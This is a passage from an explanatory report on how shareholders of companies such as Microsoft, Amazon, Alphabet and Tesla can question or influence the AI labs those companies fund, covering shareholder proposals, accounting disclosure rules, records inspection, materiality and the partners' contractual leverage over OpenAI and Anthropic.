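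SOC Investment Group's case for the proposal is mostly about Amazon's spending. Capital expenditure grew from $4.6 billion in 2015 to around $220 billion in 2026, and most of the 2026 money goes to AI infrastructure. Free cash flow, the cash left over after such spending, was minus $42 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Amazon has another $267 billion of commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. Its shares dropped 7% after third-quarter results showed capital expenditure nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates. SOC also points out that Amazon said in July 2026 it was winding down most of its own AI models to concentrate on frontier models, where its competitors have a long head start.

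SOC mentions Anthropic only once, when it notes that Amazon keeps expanding its funding of the lab. Amazon would have trouble isolating the return on that money because it gains when Anthropic's shares rise and also sells Anthropic computing power. If it counts those sales as a return on its stake in Anthropic, the stake looks better and the data centers look worse. A board that wanted to defend either investment could choose the method that made that investment look better.

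The report would only give Amazon's shareholders information, but they could use the figures to make further demands. If the return on Anthropic were poor, some might want Amazon to stop funding the lab, while others might want Amazon to press it for more revenue sooner. That pressure could easily make Anthropic less careful. The Amazon proposal is entirely about money, although SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the labs themselves acknowledge significant and perhaps existential risks to society.

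SOC filed similar proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Alphabet owns parts of Anthropic and SpaceX, so a full account of its returns on AI would have to include outside labs. Meta mainly trains its own models. Oracle depends on labs as customers. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle unveils $50B fundraising plan to fuel AI data center ambitions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Oracle announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year to build data centers for clients including OpenAI and xAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay its bills, Oracle's shareholders would suffer much as the shareholders of a company that owned part of OpenAI would. SOC published all four proposals less than a week ago, so the boards have not yet replied and shareholders have not yet voted.

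Nvidia is an obvious company to ask about lab stakes, because it has several and labs are among the main users of its chips. Shareholders don't seem to have made a proposal about those stakes, though SOC wrote to Nvidia's board on 20 November 2026 to call for significant changes in its structure and practices.

### Tesla and xAI

Tesla's shareholders have voted on a stake in an AI lab more directly than any others, though they were voting on whether to buy one. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive and largest shareholder, founded xAI in 2023 as a separate company. In June 2024, the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual shareholders sued him and Tesla's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs argued that xAI was a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla and that Musk had taken it for himself, which company law forbids directors and officers to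 do.

The plaintiffs alleged that Musk had promoted Tesla to investors as an AI company and then hired its AI engineers for xAI. He had also told Nvidia to send chips meant for Tesla to xAI and to X, his social network. Musk said he did this because Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on. The plaintiffs wanted the court to make him hand over his xAI shares. These would have gone to Tesla if the plaintiffs had won, because theirs was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

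When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, no court had ordered Musk to give up any shares. The purchase turned his xAI shares into SpaceX shares, so even if the plaintiffs won, a court would now find it harder to give them what they originally wanted.

Musk also wanted Tesla to own part of xAI, but by investing in it. He wrote in July 2025 that Tesla would have done so long ago if it were up to him. A shareholder then proposed that the board authorize an investment, and the board took no position. At the annual meeting on 6 November 2025, holders of about 1.06 billion shares voted for the proposal, holders of 916 million voted against, and holders of 473 million abstained. Without the abstentions, support was about 54%:

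1.06 ÷ (1.06 + 0.916) = 54%

But under Tesla's bylaws, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and this brought support down to 43%:

1.06 ÷ (1.06 + 0.916 + 0.473) = 43%

The proposal therefore failed. Under Microsoft's rules, it would have passed.

The vote was advisory, so Tesla was free to invest anyway. In January 2026, it agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock and told shareholders that the deal would help it bring AI into physical products on a large scale. When SpaceX bought xAI a few weeks later, Tesla's stake became a small holding in SpaceX.

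Tesla invested in xAI after more shareholders voted for the investment than against it, but this is weak evidence that they influenced the board, because Musk also wanted the investment and had far more influence over Tesla than they did. xAI probably didn't need the money, since it had announced a $20 billion funding round before Tesla signed. The vote may still have made the decision easier for Tesla's directors to defend.

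### How far a vote can push a board

Most proposals are only requests, so their effect depends on how seriously a board takes the votes. Open MIC argues that support as low as 10% often gets a company's leaders to address an issue. That may be true of companies in general, but NLPC says Microsoft did very little after a proposal won 36% support.

Shareholders can also vote against directors, but few Microsoft shareholders have done so so far. In 2025, every candidate for the company's board received at least 91.5% of the votes. NLPC opposed Reid Hoffman for the third year in a row, and he received 99%.

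At Alphabet, the founders' votes make outside support look much smaller than it is. In 2024, a misinformation proposal like the one at Microsoft won the votes of 45.7% of Alphabet's independent shareholders, according to Open MIC. Suppose that the founders and other insiders held exactly half of the votes and used all of them against it. The total in favor would then have been:

45.7% × 50% = about 23%

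Even if every independent shareholder had voted yes, the total would have been 50%, short of a majority. A low total at Alphabet can also reflect low support among independent shareholders. The 2026 climate proposal received 7.35%, according to PRI's *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*, or about 15% of the independent votes on the same assumptions. Microsoft has no controlling insiders, so the 13.36% vote for NLPC's proposal there is a fair measure of what outside shareholders wanted.

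Shareholders may soon lose the federal rule that gets their proposals onto the ballot. The SEC proposed rescinding it on 16 September 2026 (WilmerHale, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments*, 2026). If the rule is rescinded, state law and companies' own documents would determine who can file (SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*). SEC staff had already stopped responding to companies that asked for their view on excluding a proposal (Keel, May and colleagues, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). NLPC won that promise in a settlement and has filed the same request at Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder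 Proposals*, 2026).

### What a holder can ask about a stake in a lab

The federal rule lets companies leave out proposals about ordinary business, such as which products to sell, unless they raise a significant policy issue. It also lets them leave out proposals that try to micromanage. A Microsoft shareholder who wanted OpenAI to delay a particular model would probably not get onto the ballot. The same shareholder would have a better chance with a question about how Microsoft's board handles its stake. There are at least five things to ask about:

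- Board oversight. Which committee reviews the stake, how often, and does anyone on it understand AI safety?
- Conditions for further funding. What must the lab show before the partner puts in more money?
- Risk assessment. How much could the partner lose if the lab caused a serious accident, lost a major lawsuit or ran out of money?
- Consent rights. Which of the lab's decisions need the partner's agreement, and has the partner ever refused it?
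- Exit terms. When can the partner sell its shares or stop supplying the lab, and what would lead it to do so?

Shareholders already have a model for the question about oversight. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* proposes that Alphabet amend its audit committee's charter so that the committee formally oversees responsible AI development. A filer at Amazon or Microsoft could adapt the wording to cover outside labs. Boards can agree to this easily, but a committee can also review the company's stake in a lab every quarter without ever raising a concern with the lab.

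Conditions on funding could affect a lab more, because the partner would set them before it pays. A shareholder could propose that Amazon make new investments in a private lab only if the lab lets outside experts test its models for dangerous capabilities and publish what they find. But a lab can open and close a funding round before a shareholder proposal reaches a vote. The human rights filers at Microsoft submitted their proposal in July 2025 and didn't get a vote until December. Shareholders would do better to ask for a policy that covers every future investment, or to write to the board directly when they hear of a round.

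A risk assessment is probably the easiest request for other investors to support, because it concerns the partner's own money. The filers of the misinformation proposal already wanted Microsoft to assess risks to its operations and finances. They could also have asked which of those risks depend on decisions at OpenAI and what Microsoft can do about them. A partner has to disclose some facts about its stake in its accounts, but it doesn't have to explain there how its board would respond to an accident at the lab.

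Consent rights usually come from protective provisions, which are terms in a lab's charter or an investment contract that require a group of investors to agree before the lab can take certain steps. A shareholder can ask the listed partner whether it has any consent rights that bear on safety, and whether it considers safety in deciding how to use them. Shareholders who file proposals normally allow the company to omit proprietary information, so its board could answer in very general terms and call the contract confidential.

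Questions about exit terms are useful even to a shareholder who wants the partner to stay, because the answers show whether the partner could credibly threaten to leave. Amazon can now sell Anthropic shares on an exchange, subject to any restrictions it has agreed to. OpenAI is still private, so Microsoft's shares in it are harder to sell.

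## What listed partners must disclose about their stakes in labs

A Microsoft shareholder who wants to question the board about OpenAI first has to know what to ask. No US rule requires a listed company to tell its shareholders everything it knows about a private company it has invested in. The public learns about a private lab from its partners mostly because the partners have to account for their own money, which they do under several separate rules:

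| Rule | When it applies | What the public learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equity method | The partner has significant influence over the lab | The partner's gain or loss from the lab's results |
| Price-based accounting | The partner owns shares without significant influence | Changes in what the shares are worth |
| Related-party disclosure | The partner uses the equity method, among other cases | Sales to the lab and money the lab owes |
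| Major-customer rule | One customer brings in 10% or more of annual revenue | The amount, though not necessarily the customer's name |
| Regulation S-X, Rule 4-08(g) | An equity-method stake passes a 10% test | A summary of the lab's accounts |
| Regulation S-X, Rule 3-09 | An equity-method stake passes a 20% test | The lab's full accounts |
| Form 8-K | Certain events, usually within four business days | Major deals, write-downs and a few other things |

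Nearly everything that listed partners must disclose about their stakes in labs is financial. A fund can learn from Microsoft's filings how much OpenAI paid Microsoft last quarter, but not whether OpenAI's newest model passed its safety tests.

### How a partner values its stake

Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using the equity method, as companies typically do for stakes of 20% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI math is still a black box*. Under this method, the owner records what it paid, then adds its share of the other company's profits and subtracts its share of the losses.

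Microsoft does not simply take 25% of OpenAI's result, however. At the end of each period, Microsoft works out how much it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets at the values in its books, and the change since the last period is Microsoft's gain or loss. Accountants call this hypothetical liquidation at book value. It can give a very different answer from a plain percentage. Suppose a partner owns 25% of a lab but has a right to the first $10 billion in a liquidation and a quarter of anything beyond that. (These terms are invented, since Microsoft's are not in its accounts.) The lab loses $4 billion, and its net assets fall from $12 billion to $8 billion:

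Before: $10 billion + 25% × $2 billion = $10.5 billion

After: $8 billion

The partner books a loss of $2.5 billion, although a quarter of the lab's loss is only $1 billion.

The equity method also makes Microsoft's stake look small. Microsoft reported a total of $12.0 billion for all its equity-method investments on its balance sheet at the end of June 2026. A quarter of OpenAI was worth about $213 billion at the $852 billion valuation.

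Amazon and Alphabet instead value their Anthropic shares using the prices paid in share transactions. A company that holds shares in a private business without significant influence over it can usually record them at cost, then adjust the value when someone buys or sells similar shares in that business at a different price. It must also write the shares down if they lose value. Nvidia generally uses the same approach for its stakes in private companies. Once a lab goes public, these investors value their shares at the market price, as Alphabet and Nvidia did with their SpaceX shares in June. Amazon and Alphabet should first be able to do this for Anthropic in their December 2026 accounts.

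One partner can use both approaches. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic for the June quarter. Its stake is far too small to suggest significant influence, so the gain presumably came from a higher share price, regardless of whether Anthropic made a profit.

### What Amazon's $53.4 billion gain reveals

Amazon's other income for the second quarter of 2026 was $53.4 billion before tax, mainly from Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic*. This income included only part of the increase in the value of Amazon's stake, because Amazon held two kinds of Anthropic securities and accounted for them differently.

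Amazon held nonvoting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes the filing for March 2026, in which Amazon valued the preferred stock at $32.0 billion and the notes at $42.2 billion. Amazon records increases in the preferred stock's value as profit, but increases in the notes' value go into a separate line of shareholders' equity and normally reach profit only when Amazon sells or converts the notes. That line contained a gain of $36.3 billion at the time.

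By the end of June, the preferred stock was worth $92.5 billion and the notes $97.9 billion, according to INDmoney, an investing platform. Amazon had put in $10 billion of new money during the quarter, which it disclosed in its routine filing, as Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reported. Without that money, the stake grew by:

$190.4 billion − $74.2 billion − $10.0 billion = $106.2 billion

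So the $53.4 billion included about half of the increase, and someone who looked only at Amazon's profit would have missed the rest.

Amazon recorded a $53.4 billion gain because investors were paying far more for Anthropic than they had a few months earlier. Anyone who had read about the $65 billion funding round in May already knew that the price had risen. Amazon did not receive the gain in cash. The figure doesn't show Anthropic's revenue, costs or cash, and it would have been the same whether investors were excited about a safer model or about a decision to skip some tests.

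Even the share of Anthropic that Amazon owned is hard to work out. INDmoney divides the recorded value of Amazon's stake by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation and gets 19.7%. In November, Anthropic's prospectus put the stake at 14.6%. New shares issued to other investors may explain part of the difference, as may the assumptions Amazon used to value the notes, which had no market price.

According to INDmoney's report on the filing, Amazon may provide up to $15.0 billion more as Anthropic meets computing milestones, and a cap on Amazon's ownership limits how many notes it can convert. An Amazon shareholder could reasonably ask what the milestones are, because a lab that gets money for expanding its computing has a reason to expand quickly.

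Alphabet and Amazon had both reported large gains of the same kind in the first quarter. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic stake markups drove $28.7B of Alphabet profit* (2026) reports that Alphabet's gain, mainly from Anthropic, made up about $28.7 billion of its $62.6 billion profit. Amazon's gain was $16.8 billion, more than half of its pre-tax income, and the company attributed it to a funding round and the conversion of some of its notes. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, found it interesting that the companies could influence the value of their own assets. An investor that joins a funding round helps set the price at which it revalues the shares it already has.

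### Estimating OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts

The equity method should tell outsiders more about a lab's business, because it starts from the lab's own accounts. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the previous quarter. From this, journalists inferred that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Dividing Microsoft's figure by its 27% stake gives that result:

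$3.1 billion ÷ 27% = $11.5 billion

But the $3.1 billion was an after-tax figure. Calcbench's *Microsoft and Its OpenAI Losses* (2025) puts the pre-tax loss at $4.1 billion, which would make OpenAI's loss $15.2 billion. If Microsoft owned 32.5%, as it would have without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, OpenAI's loss would be $12.6 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that the increase in the loss was entirely due to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Lost $12 Billion in the Previous Quarter*. OpenAI evidently lost a lot of money, but these estimates differ by almost $4 billion, and none accounts for special rights in a liquidation.

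The method failed one quarter later, when Microsoft's stake in OpenAI increased its net income by $7.6 billion. The increase came from a dilution gain that Microsoft recorded after OpenAI reorganized its ownership in October 2025, not from profits at OpenAI. An owner can book a dilution gain when a lab issues shares to others at a high price, because the owner then has a smaller percentage of a company with more assets.

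OpenAI added another $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the September 2026 quarter, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. That could be a 25% share of an $828 million profit at OpenAI, but it could just as well be a further dilution gain minus Microsoft's share of an OpenAI loss.

These figures can also be out of date. Microsoft says it may record equity-method results up to three months late when it can't get enough financial information in time, although it includes any event in between that materially affects its accounts.

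The public gets a quarterly OpenAI figure partly because Microsoft also publishes results that exclude gains and losses on its OpenAI investment. SEC rules require a company that publishes adjusted results to show how they differ from the official ones, so Microsoft has to state how much it removed. The adjusted results still include the money OpenAI pays Microsoft for cloud services.

### Money that passes between partner and lab

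Under US accounting standards, an investor that uses the equity method for a stake in a company must disclose material transactions with that company, because the two are related parties. Microsoft uses this method for its stake in OpenAI, so its annual report gives its $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 and the $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed it at the end of June.

Microsoft was slow to disclose its losses from OpenAI. Calcbench found no mention of them in Microsoft's filings before fiscal 2025, which began in July 2024. Microsoft then reported a quarterly loss of $683 million, "primarily" from equity-method investments "including OpenAI", but did not say how much came from OpenAI. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal's Jonathan Weil argued twice within about a month that Microsoft was leaving out related-party transactions it had to report, according to Thurrott's *WSJ: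 Microsoft is Still Not Meeting Its Financial Disclosure Requirements*. Tom's Hardware reported that the filing in question neither named OpenAI nor described it as a related party.

Microsoft disclosed its percentage stake in OpenAI for the first time in October 2025, as Deep Quarry pointed out, and said how much of its promised $13 billion it had paid. By July 2026, it was calling OpenAI a related party and reporting its revenue from the company. Criticism may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI had also become a much larger customer, and the two companies had since signed a new agreement. Microsoft's auditor may also have raised the matter.

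SEC staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they often send the company written questions, known as comment letters. They might ask why a company chose a certain accounting method or didn't treat an investee as a related party. The SEC publishes the letters and replies after a review ends. It doesn't seem to have published any about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI or Amazon's stake in Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that the staff had no questions, because a review could still be open.

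Amazon has less to disclose about its business with Anthropic. Nonvoting shares don't normally give their owner significant influence, so Amazon doesn't use the equity method, and Anthropic isn't automatically its related party. In the passage that Calcbench quotes, Amazon mentions "a commercial arrangement primarily for the provision of AWS cloud services" but doesn't say how much revenue it brings in. Newsquawk points out that cloud companies often choose nonvoting preferred stock because it gives them a financial interest without control and has helped keep such deals out of formal merger reviews. Their shareholders learn less as a result, though Amazon's shareholders may now get some of the missing figures from Anthropic's own reports.

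### The 10% rule for major customers

A company must disclose in its annual accounts when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue. It must give the amount and the part of its business that earned it, but accounting standards let it withhold the customer's name. The rule applies whether or not the company owns a stake in the customer, so it would also apply to a supplier such as Oracle.

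Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2026 was $331.8 billion, so OpenAI's share was:

$24.1 billion ÷ $331.8 billion = 7.3%

That was below the 10% threshold, and Microsoft reported that no customer had exceeded it in any of the past three years. The 11% that Bishop reported for the September 2026 quarter was above it, but the rule applies to full-year revenue. If OpenAI's share stayed at that level, it would count as a major customer in the accounts for the year to June 2027. Shareholders would learn little from this, because Microsoft already reports the amount as related-party revenue. The rule would matter more at Amazon, which gives no such figure, but Anthropic would have to spend an enormous amount to reach 10% of Amazon's total revenue.

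A large company can depend heavily on a lab in one part of its business without reaching the threshold. An analysis described by Corden (2026) in *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* estimated that OpenAI provides around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. That would be a serious risk for the AI business, but the rule compares OpenAI's payments with Microsoft's total revenue, including sales from Office and Xbox. *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* noted in May 2026 that Microsoft did not have to report how concentrated its AI customers were. The SEC separately expects companies to describe major risks, including dependence on a few customers, but gives them more discretion over what to include.

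### When a partner must publish the lab's accounts

Regulation S-X, which contains the SEC's rules for financial statements, can require a partner to publish a private lab's accounts. Under Rule 4-08(g), a company must summarize the assets, liabilities, revenue and profit of its equity-method investees if they pass any of three tests at the 10% level, individually or together. Rule 3-09 requires full financial statements for an investee that passes the investment or income test at 20%. For Microsoft and OpenAI, the tests compare:

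| Test | Comparison | Microsoft at June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | Value of the stake in Microsoft's books, against Microsoft's total assets | At most $12.0 billion of $758.4 billion, or 1.6% |
| Assets | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's total assets, against its own total assets | Passes at 10% only if OpenAI has more than about $303 billion |
| Income | Microsoft's share of OpenAI's pre-tax profit or loss, against its own pre-tax income | 3.9%, using Microsoft's reported gain |

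The asset test applies only to the summary accounts. OpenAI doesn't publish its total assets, so outsiders can't check that one. The income test needs a closer look. Microsoft reported $6.5 billion of net gains from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 and $165.9 billion of pre-tax income:

$6.5 billion ÷ $165.9 billion = 3.9%

In fiscal 2025, Microsoft's $4.8 billion loss from OpenAI was also 3.9% of its $123.6 billion pre-tax income. The test uses only the size of the amount, so a loss counts the same as a profit.

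The test is based on Microsoft's share of what OpenAI itself earned or lost, so the 2026 figure, which came mostly from the dilution gain, isn't quite the right one to use. The gain could have masked a large loss, but Microsoft's share of that loss would have had to be about $16.6 billion to reach 10%. If that share were 25%, OpenAI would have had to lose around $66 billion in a year.

Even a loss that big might not be enough for the income test to make OpenAI's accounts public. Since 2021, the test has also had a revenue part, which applies when both companies have had material revenue for two years. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would have to exceed 10% of Microsoft's own, so OpenAI would need revenue of about $133 billion.

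A stake in a lab can have a much larger effect on a partner's results in a single quarter. OpenAI's $3.1 billion effect in the September 2025 quarter equaled about 11% of Microsoft's net income. But the version of the rule for quarterly reports has a 20% threshold and requires companies to publish less information.

Microsoft's annual report for 2026 contains no separate accounts for OpenAI. Its list of exhibits doesn't include a contract with OpenAI either, although companies have to file certain contracts that their business substantially depends on. Shareholders therefore have to rely on Microsoft's summaries to find out what rights it has at OpenAI.

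The tests are even less useful for Anthropic. They're meant for investments that a company consolidates or accounts for under the equity method, so Amazon could put $190.4 billion of Anthropic securities on its balance sheet without publishing Anthropic's accounts. None of these rules requires the estimate of returns that SOC Investment Group wants from Amazon's board.

### The lawsuit over Microsoft's statements

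Shareholders can sue if a partner's disclosures are false or misleading. In a suit reported in June 2026, investors accuse Microsoft of making overly positive claims about its AI assistant, Copilot, and its partnership with OpenAI. They also allege that it hid weakness in its cloud business while spending billions on AI infrastructure (Okemwa, 2026, *Investors say Microsoft inflated Copilot's success and OpenAI partnership*).

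There doesn't seem to be a ruling yet, and Microsoft did not set out a defense in the annual report it filed about six weeks after news of the suit. The report's note on legal matters describes only one case, about LinkedIn's advertising in Ireland. Microsoft wrote that management doesn't expect any other claims to have a material adverse effect. It had set aside $553 million for all legal liabilities and estimated that about $400 million in further losses was reasonably possible.

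In suits like this one, investors must generally show that a company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Companies often reply that the statement was an honest opinion or was too vague for anyone to rely on. Federal law also protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Investors would find it hard to sue over a statement like "Our partnership with OpenAI is going very well," and easier to sue over a false figure for OpenAI's cloud spending.

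If the case gets past a motion to dismiss, the investors could demand internal documents, some of which might concern OpenAI. Federal law normally pauses such demands until then. Courts can also keep confidential documents secret, so what the investors learn may not reach other shareholders. Microsoft would pay any damages, so its current shareholders would bear the cost. OpenAI might feel some pressure to give Microsoft more accurate information, but the investors aren't suing to change how it develops AI.

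### Inspecting a partner's books

Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia are Delaware corporations, so their shareholders can also ask to inspect certain books and records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. A shareholder must have a proper purpose, such as valuing their shares or investigating possible wrongdoing by the company's managers. Curiosity about a lab's safety practices is not enough. A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing needs enough evidence to make the suspicion credible, but not enough to win a lawsuit.

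Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. The law now lists the records a shareholder can normally get, such as board minutes, materials given to the board, and annual financial statements for the past three years. Emails between managers usually aren't on the list. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records in reasonable detail, and the records must be specifically related to the purpose. The company can require the shareholder to keep them confidential.

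Suppose Amazon's directors discussed a dangerous flaw in an Anthropic model before approving another investment. A shareholder with credible evidence that the directors had ignored warnings could ask for the minutes and any presentation they received, because those would be Amazon's records even though they were about Anthropic. The shareholder couldn't use this right to demand test results from Anthropic.

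Delaware law lets a shareholder inspect a subsidiary's records in some circumstances, but it defines a subsidiary as an entity whose affairs the parent controls, and Amazon doesn't control Anthropic. An Amazon shareholder might still be able to get Anthropic's test results as board materials if Anthropic had sent them to Amazon's board, but would have a much harder time if only Amazon's engineers had them.

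Microsoft is a Washington corporation, and under Washington law its shareholders can ask for excerpts from board minutes and accounting records, among other things. The demand must be in good faith and for a proper purpose, and the records must be directly connected with that purpose. The statute covers Microsoft's records, so it gives shareholders no right to inspect OpenAI's files. A shareholder could use the records to decide whether to sue Microsoft's directors for poor oversight, or to write a better-informed shareholder proposal, if a confidentiality agreement permits it.

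Inspection is probably most useful after something has gone wrong, because before an accident a shareholder will rarely have enough evidence of wrongdoing to justify looking for the warnings.

### When a lab's safety failure would be material

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

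Suppose that Microsoft learns of a serious and still secret safety failure at OpenAI. It thinks there's a 2% chance that regulators will shut down OpenAI's models for a year, and that this would cost Microsoft all of its revenue from OpenAI. At the September 2026 rate, that revenue is about $40 billion a year, so the expected loss is:

2% × $40 billion = $0.8 billion

This is about 0.2% of Microsoft's annual revenue. If the chance were 30%, the expected loss would be $12 billion, or about 3%. Accountants often use 5% of profit as a rough starting point for deciding whether an error is material, but the SEC's staff has warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone. Investors might also care about effects of the failure that this calculation omits. For example, in June 2026 Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centers, and it could have trouble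 filling some of that capacity without OpenAI.

The value of the stake would be a poor warning sign in Microsoft's accounts. Its equity-method investments stood at $12.0 billion, while its share of OpenAI was worth about $213 billion. Even if the whole $12.0 billion was for OpenAI, the stake could lose about 94% of its market value before it was worth less than the figure in the books:

1 − ($12.0 billion ÷ $213 billion) = 94%

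A disaster could therefore wipe out most of OpenAI's value without Microsoft immediately writing down its stake. Amazon reports its Anthropic stake at much closer to market value, so a comparable fall in Anthropic's value would be far more likely to appear in Amazon's accounts.

Materiality also leaves out harm that doesn't affect investors. If an OpenAI model helped someone carry out an attack that hurt thousands of people but barely affected Microsoft's income or reputation, the attack might not be material to Microsoft. A minor leak of customers' passwords could be material if it caused large companies to leave Microsoft's cloud.

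Companies don't always have to disclose material information. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that, under one of the main securities rules, investors can bring a fraud claim over a company's silence only if that silence makes something the company did say misleading. If Microsoft told investors that it knew of no serious safety problems at OpenAI when its executives had read about one, it would be in a much worse legal position than if it had said nothing.

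Specific rules can still create a duty to disclose. In its regular reports, a company must discuss important risks, and any known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to materially affect its results. It must file a Form 8-K if it concludes that it needs to take a material write-down, or that a cybersecurity incident affecting systems it owns or uses is material. The theft of a lab's model wouldn't automatically count as an incident at the partner, but an attack that spread from the lab into Microsoft's systems could. Nasdaq, where all four partners trade, also generally requires companies to disclose material news promptly, but it allows delays in some circumstances, and shareholders can't easily enforce the rule in court.

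In June 2026, while still private, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its latest models after a government order, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about one of its models beforehand, according to headlines in The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Amazon's shareholders didn't need a filing to learn about the suspension, which became public almost immediately, but they couldn't have known about Jassy's concerns unless someone told them.

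Whether Amazon should have disclosed those concerns would depend on how serious they were, how likely they seemed to lead to an order, and what Amazon had already told investors about Anthropic. Form 8-K has no item covering a chief executive's worries about a company his own company has invested in. Amazon's end-of-June accounts wouldn't have helped investors much either. They showed a far more valuable stake than in March, largely because of prices from a funding round before the order.

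A shareholder can try to learn more by asking at an annual meeting whether the partner knows of any serious safety problem at the lab. If the partner answers, it must not mislead investors, so a specific answer could be useful. For the same reason, its lawyers will probably advise it to say that it takes safety seriously and doesn't comment on other companies.

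## What a listed partner can make a lab do

A shareholder who wins over Microsoft's board has only satisfied the first premise of the argument for indirect reach. Microsoft also has to be able to move OpenAI, and it has to want to. Its ability could come from four kinds of power:

- Votes. The partner helps elect the lab's directors and approve mergers.
- A place in the boardroom. A director votes on the board's decisions, while an observer reads the papers and hears the discussion but has no vote.
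- Contract rights. The partner can hold the lab to terms it has signed, or refuse consent where the lab needs it.
- Dependence. The lab needs the partner's computing capacity or money, so it can't easily ignore what the partner wants.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, listed partners get most of their power from contracts and dependence.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft owns roughly 25% of OpenAI but can't use that stake to choose the board, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director. After the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which let it follow the board's discussions. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were looking into the partnership. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), Microsoft would still receive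 information from OpenAI, and OpenAI would hold regular meetings for its backers, partly about safety and security.

Contracts with OpenAI gave Microsoft bargaining power. From 2019, OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In January 2025, the companies loosened this to a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to provide it. When OpenAI sought to turn its business into a public benefit corporation later that year, press reports said that it needed Microsoft's agreement, which would have let Microsoft delay the plan until it accepted the terms.

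The companies announced those terms on 28 October 2025. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and stay exclusive until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until an independent panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI also committed to buy the extra $250 billion of cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal.

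Almost everything Microsoft is known to have gained was commercial. The announcement mentioned "appropriate safety guardrails" on Microsoft's use of models after AGI, but didn't specify them. OpenAI also needed state officials to accept the restructuring, and they evidently used that power to get a safety commitment in writing. Stokel-Walker reports that, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Microsoft may have supported this in private, but there is no public sign that it used its own power over the restructuring to get a written safety commitment.

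Microsoft's exclusive rights ended a few months later. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the companies changed their agreement in April 2026 to let OpenAI offer its models and products on other platforms. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported the end of exclusive access in late July. OpenAI still shared revenue with Microsoft, and these payments are part of the $24.1 billion Microsoft received from it in fiscal 2026.

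Microsoft can't do much by withholding money either. It had paid $11.9 billion of its promised $13 billion by the end of June 2026, as 陆 notes. The remaining $1.1 billion is less than 1% of what OpenAI raised in its March round:

$1.1 billion ÷ $122 billion = 0.9%

OpenAI still depends on Microsoft's data centers and would struggle to replace them quickly. But cutting OpenAI off would cost Microsoft 11% of its quarterly revenue, by Bishop's figure. Microsoft could more plausibly refuse to build the next data center, but OpenAI is now free to order it from another company.

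### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

On the day Anthropic listed, Amazon and Google together owned 28% of it and had no vote on general matters. They hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares. These shares can carry votes only after Amazon or Google sells them and, according to Anthropic's prospectus, they generally turn into voting shares if the buyer is unaffiliated. Even then, the founders' special share outvotes all the ordinary shares combined, and a separate trust chooses most of the directors.

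Contracts also limit Google's ownership of Anthropic to 14.99% and Amazon's to 12%, but each company can waive its own limit, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon held 14.6% after the listing, so either it waived its limit or the contract measures ownership differently.

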